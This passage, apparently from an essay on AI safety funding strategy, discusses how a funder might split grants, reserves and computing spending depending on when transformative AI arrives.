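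If transformative AI were ten years away, the funder would do most of its spending on training and new organisations in the first three or four years, so that the first trainees could become mentors and the best organisations could grow. Spending on computing could wait until those people had experiments to run. The funder would also keep a larger reserve, because it would have time to learn from the first grants.

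A funder who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive can start with the spending that the two plans share. Taking the smaller amount in each row gives $250 million of grants and a $50 million reserve. Most of those grants could go out in the first year, with experienced teams getting priority among the new organisations. The best use of the remaining $200 million depends on the date. Much of it should go to computing if AI agents begin to do reliable safety research with little supervision, or to training and new organisations if progress slows.
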